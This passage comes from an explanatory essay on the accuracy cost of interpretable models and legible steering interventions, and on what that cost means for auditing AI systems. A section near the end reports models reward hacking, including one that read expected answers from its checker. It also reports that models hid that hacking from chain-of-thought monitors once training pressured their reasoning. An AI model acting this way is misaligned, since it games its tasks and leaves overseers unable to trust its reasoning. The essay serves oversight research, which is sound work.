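Semenova and colleagues calculate those chances for simple models scattered at random among the complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are good, the probability that none of 526 simple models is good is $0.99^{526}$, or about 0.5%. But the shares they measured on 38 public datasets, using decision trees seven levels deep, were far below 1%. Even the "large" shares of good trees were around $10^{-37}$%. Much of the reason is probably how the trees are counted, since a full tree of that depth has 128 leaves and random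 labels would all be right only about $3 \times 10^{-37}$% of the time. Still, random scattering would need something like $10^{39}$ simple models to hit a good one, so where simple models do well on these datasets, they must be better placed than chance would put them.

On the datasets with the largest shares, five learning methods, including logistic regression and a basic decision tree, came within about 5 percentage points of each other, which fits the theory. But the margin $\theta$ was also 5 points, so a simple model could be 5 points worse than the best and still count as good. That gap is larger than the losses of roughly 1 to 2 points in the closest comparisons of reward models and safety filters. Semenova and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the theorem's conditions are hard to verify in practice.

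The argument also depends on noise. Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that when outcomes are partly random, a model's loss varies more from sample to sample, so complex models overfit. Engineers respond by choosing from a simpler class of models, where a larger share perform about equally well. Rudin concedes that the effect may be weaker without noise. For example, whether a borrower will default is uncertain even with a full credit record, while whether a photograph shows a chair is not. Rudin puts vision and language in the noise-free group and accepts that very complex networks dominate both.

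### Evidence from tables of data

For noisy tabular data, the evidence mostly supports Rudin. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares models that predict loan defaults from 23 facts about a person's credit history. An eight-layer neural network was right 72.2% of the time and boosted trees 72.3%. Logistic regression reached 73.1%, an additive risk model 73.8% and a decision tree with seven leaves about 72%. Accuracy varied by about 2 points between test sets, so the models effectively tied. The company that supplied the data had held a competition to explain black-box models, and the organisers thought no accurate interpretable model existed.

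*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) has a similar result for heart disease. An explainable boosting machine, which adds up readable effects of the inputs, scored 0.8430, against 0.8439 for a standard boosted-tree model. The explainable model processed 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while a large pre-trained neural network for tabular data took 19 minutes and scored 0.8440.

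Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Rethinking GA2Ms*. Their additive model, which has a curve for each input and a surface for each pair, ranked 11th of 29 methods on 100 regression datasets and 7th of 32 on 200 classification datasets. When they removed a region of the data from training and tested the model there, its fit worsened less than that of LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree method, on 18 of 22 datasets. However, a model like this with 50 inputs has 1,225 pairwise surfaces, which is a lot to read.

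Some results do show legible models performing worse. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which random forests beat the main transparent method by an average of just under 5 points. *TabTune* (2025) reports that pre-trained networks for tables are typically 2 to 4 points more accurate than boosted trees. If legible models only match boosted trees, they would trail these networks, although the heart disease study found no such difference.

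*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models also lose performance when inputs matter mainly in combination. Suppose a lamp is lit when an odd number of three switches are up, and all eight settings are equally common. The best-fitting sum of single and pairwise effects predicts 0.5 for every setting, which is no better than guessing, even though the rule itself is legible. A large measured loss in performance may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong kind of legible model.

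### Whether language models meet the conditions

Many equally good language models probably exist, since training from different random starting points tends to give similar losses. It is less clear whether language modelling meets the noise condition. Rudin's description fits a question with one right answer, but predicting the next word of "we had lunch at the" is a noisy problem. In Rudin's account, though, noise gives simple models an advantage because complex ones overfit, and developers have so much text that overfitting is a smaller worry. Adebayo and the Guide Labs team, for example, used 1.2 trillion tokens in Steerling-8B's main training run. But engineers often build interventions from a few hundred examples, so a restriction could help there.

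Closeness is the most doubtful condition. Gao and colleagues' sparse networks matched ordinary ones only by being larger and using much more compute to train. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes keeping larger sparse networks readable as a challenge. Steerling-8B's small and apparently fixed offset is more encouraging, but that model keeps an unlabelled path.

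Gao and colleagues also describe a method that could test how close a sparse network is to a particular model. They train a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary one, using linear maps called bridges to convert between the two networks' activations. Training requires every mixture of sparse and ordinary layers to predict text well. If a sparse layer can replace an ordinary one without making predictions much worse, then the ordinary layer has a simple substitute.

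Even if there is a simple model nearby, it may not be legible. In the theorem, a simple class is a smaller or less flexible one, whether or not people can read its members. A steering vector is about as simple as an intervention can be, yet the "honesty" vector has no description that a person can check. Sparsity seems to help people explain single weights, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports, but explaining single weights is much easier than following millions of them together.

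A model can also be partly legible without being simple. In the 2021 review *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and colleagues argue that some vision networks that compare a picture with known cases are as accurate as unconstrained networks. These are large neural networks, so an argument about small classes of models doesn't explain why they work.

The many-models argument may apply better to interventions than to whole language models. An intervention only has to change one behaviour, while the rest of the model supplies the grammar and knowledge. Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that $v$ and $v + v_0$ can have the same effect implies that a working vector may come with a whole family of equally good ones, which is a kind of Rashomon set. Let the columns of a matrix $D$ be labelled feature directions, and let $w$ be their strengths. For a small push, a legible substitute only needs

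$$J D w \approx J v,$$

where $J$ again holds the sensitivity of the model's outputs to its activations. This is easier to satisfy than $Dw \approx v$. Kharlapenko and colleagues' cleaned task vectors, which copy what a vector does and not where it points, suggest that such substitutes exist for simple tasks.

Semenova and colleagues suggest a quick way to judge whether a simple model is worth searching for, which is to run several standard methods and compare their performance. If the methods perform alike, the Rashomon set may be large. Steering doesn't look promising by this test, because the single vectors in studies using AxBench's concepts scored from 0.03 to 0.72. This is weak evidence, though, since some of the vectors were probably badly trained.

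### When a legible model is hard to find

An engineer may be unable to find a legible model even if a perfect one exists. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules of the form "$A_1$ or $A_2$ or $A_3$", where each part is a list of conditions joined by "and". A bank might approve a loan if the applicant has a long credit history and low debt, or owns a house and has a job, or has a guarantor. If a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no fast method can always learn an accurate rule of this form from examples.

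Learning becomes fast if the learner may write the same rule differently. Let $a$ stand for a long history, $b$ for low debt, $c$ for owning a house, $d$ for having a job and $e$ for having a guarantor. The bank's rule is then

$$(a \land b) \lor (c \land d) \lor e \;=\; (a \lor c \lor e) \land (a \lor d \lor e) \land (b \lor c \lor e) \land (b \lor d \lor e).$$

The version on the right has four clauses that must all hold, and the first is "long history or owns a house or has a guarantor". With $n$ conditions and their opposites, there are up to $(2n)^3$ possible clauses, which is 64,000 for $n = 20$. The learner can start with all of them and delete every clause that an approved application violates. The result predicts well but may contain thousands of clauses. In this example, the legible form needs fewer examples, because the number required grows roughly with $n$ instead of $n^3$, but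 it is much harder to compute.

This hardness result concerns the worst cases, and real problems can be easier. An algorithm found the seven-leaf credit tree in 8.1 seconds. Rudin uses decision trees to show how people can mistake the limits of a search method for limits of interpretable models. The statistician Leo Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction, judging them by CART, a 1984 method that chooses splits by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole. Newer algorithms do, and Rudin reports that they find small, accurate trees within minutes.

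The extra searching still takes time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly search for sparse models take significantly longer to train. In steering, a dictionary of 131,000 features has about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible sets of five features. Engineers usually rank features individually or add them one by one, so they could easily miss a better set.

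### Four sources of the cost

A legible intervention can be less effective because concepts are missing, a person can read only so much, the tools are imperfect, or the search is incomplete. One way to separate these losses is to add their causes one at a time while keeping side effects equal. The numbers below are invented.

| Best intervention using | Success | Added loss | Source of the loss |
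|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 80% | – | – |
| Any number of named concepts | 77% | 3 points | Missing concepts |
| At most ten named concepts | 72% | 5 points | Reading limits |
| At most ten features from the available dictionary | 64% | 8 points | Imperfect tools |
| The ten features that the search found | 62% | 2 points | Search difficulty |

The total loss is 18 points, and better tools and a complete search would recover 10 of them. Adding the limits in a different order could change how the 18 points are divided among them. With little data, fitting fewer parameters could also offset some of the loss.

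Adding concepts reduces the loss from *missing concepts* if somebody can name them, and more data helps with rare concepts. More compute helps only indirectly, by making it easier to find candidate concepts. *XNNTab* (2025), for example, uses sparse autoencoder features to build a readable network for tables, which matches a boosted-tree model on two datasets and falls slightly short on three others. For any fixed list, the loss can't fall below $I(Y;X\mid C)$, the information about $Y$ that $X$ carries beyond the listed concepts $C$. To measure this loss, researchers could lengthen the list in stages, without limiting how many concepts the model uses, and compare each version with a copy that also has an unlabelled channel. If the gap stops shrinking, what remains probably comes from patterns that nobody has named.

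*Reading limits* are the hardest to remove, because concepts, data and compute don't change how many parts a person can keep in mind. Software can group related parts under one label, but then somebody has to check the groups. Researchers could vary the number of parts in an intervention and measure both how well it works and how well readers predict its effects. If adding parts stops improving the intervention while readers can still follow it, as might happen with the five ozone measurements, then reading limits don't make it less effective.

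Some of the effectiveness lost to legibility comes from imperfect tools, such as wrong labels and SAE encoders that can't represent a negative push along a feature. Better methods can fix both, and more data and compute allow larger dictionaries. To measure this loss, researchers could train a small network with concepts placed in known directions, then steer it once with the true directions and once with those an SAE finds. If side effects are equal, any difference in how well the steering works comes from the SAE.

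More compute reduces *search difficulty* unless there are too many combinations to try. Researchers can first test this by giving the search ten times the compute and checking whether the score rises. For small problems, they can also compare the result with the true optimum. Some algorithms for sparse decision trees can prove that no better tree exists within given limits, and a similar proof for small sets of features would show how far the usual shortcuts fall below the optimum.

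### Teaching people new concepts

Which models are legible depends on the reader, so training the reader can change the answer. If somebody learns a new concept, the legible class $\mathcal{H}_I$ grows to a larger class $\mathcal{H}_I'$, and the inequality from the start of this section applies again:

$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}_I'} R(h) \le \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}_I} R(h).$$

Learning can therefore lower the floor but never raise it. It can also ease the reading limit. For example, a chess player who knows what a fork is can describe in one word a position that would take a beginner several sentences.

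People who study examples of an unlabelled direction might learn the wrong concept. They might conclude that the direction represents long replies when it represents hedging, because the hedged replies they saw were also long. To test for this, researchers could teach one group from sorted examples, leave another group untaught, and ask both to predict what the intervention will do to new inputs, which should include short hedged replies and long confident ones. If the taught group predicts better on those as well, the direction has become at least partly legible to them.

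Nobody seems to have measured how much of the lost effectiveness such teaching could recover for language models. The teaching would also take time for every new reader, so an intervention built on fifty newly taught concepts might be legible only to the few people who had learned them.

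## What the cost means for auditing AI systems

Giving up some effectiveness to make an intervention legible makes sense only if somebody uses the legibility. The main users are auditors, who may work for the developer, a customer or a regulator, and who check how a system behaves and why. Losing a few points of effectiveness may be worthwhile if readable parts let an auditor find a fault that tests would miss, but not if the labels are wrong or the auditor could have learned the same thing from a log file.

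### What an auditor needs

Suppose a bank steers its chatbot so that it stops recommending particular shares. An auditor needs to know which version of the model the bank steered, at which layer, in which direction and how strongly. The auditor also needs to predict the effects, such as whether the chatbot will still explain what a share is. Someone has to notice if the intervention stops working when customers write in Polish. Another auditor who repeats the work should reach the same finding.

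An unlabelled vector meets some of these needs. The bank can hand over the vector's few thousand numbers and its settings, and anyone with the model can repeat the intervention exactly. Behavioural tests will find the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test for. Prediction is harder, because nobody can tell from the numbers what else the vector will do.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people can intervene in an automated system only if they can tell where an intervention would apply and what effect it would have. Herrmann means a user who steps in temporarily, such as a driver whose self-parking car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree. The driver could just take over, but Herrmann thinks the driver should also know whether the car lacks a suitable sensor or has misread its sensor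 data. Similarly, it is useful for the bank's auditor to know that the intervention fails in Polish, but knowing why would help the auditor guess which other languages to try.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) separates two properties of AI agents that people often confuse, auditability and legibility. An agent is auditable if authorised people can reconstruct and verify what it did, which requires tamper-evident logs of its inputs, tool calls and outputs. It is legible if people can understand how it reached its decisions, which reviewers may be unable to do even with those logs.

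An intervention can be auditable without being legible, and vice versa. The bank's vector is auditable if the bank keeps it on file with its settings, even though nobody can interpret it. If an engineer turns down a feature labelled "financial advice" without recording by how much, the intervention is legible but no auditor can reconstruct it.

Making an intervention auditable also barely reduces its effectiveness, because keeping a record of a vector doesn't limit which vector the engineer may choose. The losses measured in studies of steering, concept bottlenecks and filters come from making interventions legible. Logs have other drawbacks (Bengio and colleagues note that they can contain sensitive data and so need protection), but improving effectiveness is not a good reason to skip them.

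### Labels that fail when somebody checks them

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on Claude 3 Sonnet with a smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. As usual, the labels were based on passages that activate each feature, not on its effects. Ronge and colleagues counted a feature as representing a concept only if it responded reliably to the concept in the input and changing the feature also changed the concept in the output.

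One feature in layer 18, labelled as mentions of coffee, did well. It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

A feature in layer 29 had almost the same label, "references to coffee", but it responded to the letters "coff", so it was also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" where it had previously written "coffin". Another feature, supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on photographic exposure, and suppressing it affected both meanings.

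Other labels proved accurate, including fairly abstract ones for regret and for conditional phrases such as "would have". But the steering strengths that worked ranged from 2 for coffee to 15 for the conditional phrases. Steering in early layers tended to make the model's output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect. So even an accurate label leaves out much of what an auditor would want to know before predicting an effect.

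Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so we can't tell from their study how often labels are wrong. They argue that a few easily found failures are reason enough for concern in safety-critical uses. I think the failures are a good reason to test every label that a safety claim depends on, but a weak reason to abandon labels, because an auditor who discovers the funeral problem can rename the feature and carry on.

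Labels also depend on the SAE that produced the features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. In an SAE with about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across starting values. They found the same instability in three language models and several SAE designs. The widely used TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of features active, was less stable than an older design that uses a sparsity penalty.

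Suppose an intervention uses five features, and each has an independent 30% chance of appearing in another auditor's SAE. The chance that all five appear is $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%. The real chance may be higher, since features that matter for behaviour could be more stable than average, but a second auditor still can't count on finding the same five. More training data may not fix this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that extra data helps less and less, and that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

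The bank can still repeat the intervention by keeping the original SAE on file. But this instability undermines the claim that the five features are *the* parts from which the model builds its financial advice. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

### Turning a label into evidence

The most direct test of a label is still whether it helps readers predict an intervention's effects on new prompts. Someone other than the auditor should write those prompts, after the auditor has fixed the label and the steering strength. The prompts should include near misses, because the "coff" feature would pass any test with only questions about drinks.

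Suppose a test of the "coff" feature uses 100 prompts about coffee and 100 about coffins, coffers and the like (the numbers are invented). For each prompt, readers predict whether suppressing the feature will change the wording of the reply.

| What readers know | Coffee prompts correct | Other prompts correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| "References to coffee" | 90 | 20 | 55% |
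| "Words that begin with coff" | 90 | 85 | 87.5% |

The original label improves on guessing by 5 points, which could easily be chance with 200 prompts, while the corrected label improves on it by 37.5 points. Without the no-label group for comparison, an auditor might be impressed by 90 correct answers out of 100 and never learn that the label was wrong.

Even if every label passes, the labelled parts may account for only some of what the intervention does. To measure how much, an auditor can split a steering vector into the part built from labelled features and the remainder, then run each alone. If $E$ is the change in the target behaviour, there are two reasonable ways to calculate the share that the labelled part explains:

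$$\frac{E(\text{labelled part})}{E(\text{whole vector})} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \frac{E(\text{remainder})}{E(\text{whole vector})}.$$

Suppose the bank's vector cuts the proportion of replies that recommend particular shares from 40% to 10%, a drop of 30 points. The labelled part alone cuts it by 21 points, and the remainder alone by 6. The labelled part then accounts for 70% of the drop if we divide its own effect by the total (21/30), or 80% if we first subtract the remainder's effect from the total (24/30). The two figures differ because the parts together cut the proportion by 3 points more than the sum of their separate effects, so the bank should report both.

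An audit should also repeat the calculation for side effects. A remainder that contributes little to the target behaviour could still cause most of the damage to the chatbot's arithmetic, and an auditor who saw only the 70–80% figure would look for the cause of that damage in the wrong place.

A high explained share means little if the labelled part contains unlabelled information, as the scores in a leaky concept bottleneck do. Each label therefore has to pass the prediction test before its part counts as explained. The figure also has to separate named parts from unnamed ones, which the 87.6% reported for Steerling-8B doesn't do. Because SAE features are so unstable, both tests are worth repeating with a second SAE. The features would probably differ, but the audit has still been reproduced if readers predict effects about as well and the explained share is similar.

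### How training can empty a readable signal

A label or written explanation that passes every test today can become misleading if training rewards the model for making it look good. Developers penalise models for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. In one training run, Google accidentally applied this penalty to the model's written reasoning as well, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

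Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Over the same period, characteristics of its solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. Anyone who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

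During training, the share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A perfect reader of that reasoning could therefore have caught 88.8% of the hacks at the start and 63.6% at the end, which is a serious loss but still most of them.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures may not carry over to larger runs.

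Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Anthropic exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes, and the same error affected two earlier models. (CoT, or chain of thought, is another name for written reasoning.) This exposure gives outsiders less reason to trust the reasoning, although Redwood doesn't show that it made the reasoning less informative, and one of its researchers guesses that other aspects of Anthropic's training matter more.

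Redwood suggests a check that auditors could ask any developer to run. The developer takes random training episodes, alters only the written reasoning, and sees whether the reward changes. If it does, training is putting pressure on the reasoning. The same check would work for labelled features or concept scores, since a developer can alter those separately too.

Passing that check doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is free from training pressure. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers gave a model a task that it could pass only by cheating, such as reading the expected answer from the program that checked its work. They penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the final output but not in the reasoning. The model began to avoid the phrase in its reasoning too, typically writing "answer" instead. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to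 monitor* (2026) warns more generally that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

All of these cases involve written reasoning. The same thing could presumably happen if a developer trained a model against labelled features, because a network can often represent the same information in more than one way. A developer who wants to use a readable signal for auditing should therefore keep it out of the reward, and an auditor should ask for evidence that the developer did so.

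### Three policies

A developer whose best legible intervention is weaker than its best opaque one has three main options. It can use the legible one and accept the weaker effect. It can use the opaque one and rely on behavioural tests. Or it can pair the opaque one with a legible monitor, such as labelled features or written rules that flag suspicious cases, and report how much of the intervention's effect remains unexplained.

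Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant receives 1,000 dangerous requests a month. The opaque intervention stops 95% of them and the legible one stops 85%, with equal side effects. Occasionally a fault appears, perhaps because users discover a new way to phrase requests, and lets through another 400 a month until somebody finds the fault.

| Policy | Missed per month, no fault | Time to find a fault | Missed in a year without a fault | Missed in a year with one fault |
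|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legible intervention | 150 | 1 month | 1,800 | 2,200 |
| Opaque, with behavioural tests | 50 | 6 months | 600 | 3,000 |
| Opaque, with legible monitor | 50 | 2 months | 600 | 1,400 |

The choice between the legible intervention and the opaque one with tests depends on how likely a fault is. If $p$ is the chance of one fault in a year, the expected number of misses is $1{,}800 + 400p$ for the legible intervention and $600 + 2{,}400p$ for the opaque one. These are equal when $p$ is 0.6, so the legible intervention is better only if $p$ is higher than that.

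The monitored version does better on these numbers whether or not a fault occurs, but only because it finds faults in two months. Suppose that monitoring can't detect faults in the unexplained part of the intervention, so they take six months to find, and that the chance of a fault being in that part equals its share of the effect. If a quarter of the effect is unexplained, faults take three months to find on average, and a year with one fault brings 1,800 misses. If half is unexplained, such a year brings 2,200 misses, the same as with the legible intervention. Reporting the unexplained share is therefore useful in practice, although faults may not be distributed in proportion to it.

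The amount of effectiveness lost to legibility matters just as much. If the legible intervention stopped 94% of requests, it would miss 720 in a year without a fault and 1,120 in a year with one. It would beat the monitored version whenever the chance of a fault was above 30%. Some of the closest comparisons of filters and reward models found losses of only a point or two. When the loss is that small, the legible intervention is often the sensible choice. It is also the best choice when somebody has to justify each decision, or when a single undiscovered fault could do irreversible harm.

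Behavioural tests are enough when failures are easy to see and reverse. If a vector meant to make a chatbot polite stops working, customers will complain within days. Tests are much weaker protection against rare failures. If 3,000 random tests find no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or 1,000 failures in a million messages. This estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers depend heavily on such testing because people can read the constitution but not the finished network.

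The monitored policy suits cases where the opaque intervention is much better and its failures are serious, but it needs the most upkeep. The developer has to keep the monitor out of training, as Google's accident shows, and limit the number of flags. Bengio and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who see too many confirmation requests begin approving them without looking. A monitor can also make things worse if the developer cuts back on behavioural tests because the monitor seems to be working. If a blind monitor caused the developer to take ten months to find a fault, the year's misses would rise to 4,600.

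### What the EU's AI Act requires

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include many systems for hiring and credit scoring but not ordinary chatbots. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover topics such as the system's accuracy and limitations and how people can oversee it.

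Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Neither article explicitly requires that people be able to read a system's internal workings. Their wording would allow a bank to use an opaque credit model with an opaque intervention, as long as staff could interpret the scores, knew when the scores were unreliable and could overrule them. It is uncertain how strictly regulators will interpret "sufficiently transparent". Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of the main elements of certain decisions that affect them, so providers have some reason to prefer legible parts.

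The Act is more explicit about auditability. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so a provider that keeps these logs might comply with the article even if it uses an unreadable steering vector.

Meeting the wording of Article 14 doesn't guarantee useful oversight, because an overseer may have a stop button but be unable to tell when to press it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when to act and the power to do so. Without these, oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm that they can't prevent.

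The kind of legibility that helps also depends on the overseer's job. In one of Gaube and colleagues' examples, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who must decide quickly about one patient needs to see which region the tool flagged and how confident it was. A list of 200 labelled features would probably get in the way. A safety officer who watches for gradual changes over thousands of scans has more time and could make better use of the list.

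The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, had postponed them. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.
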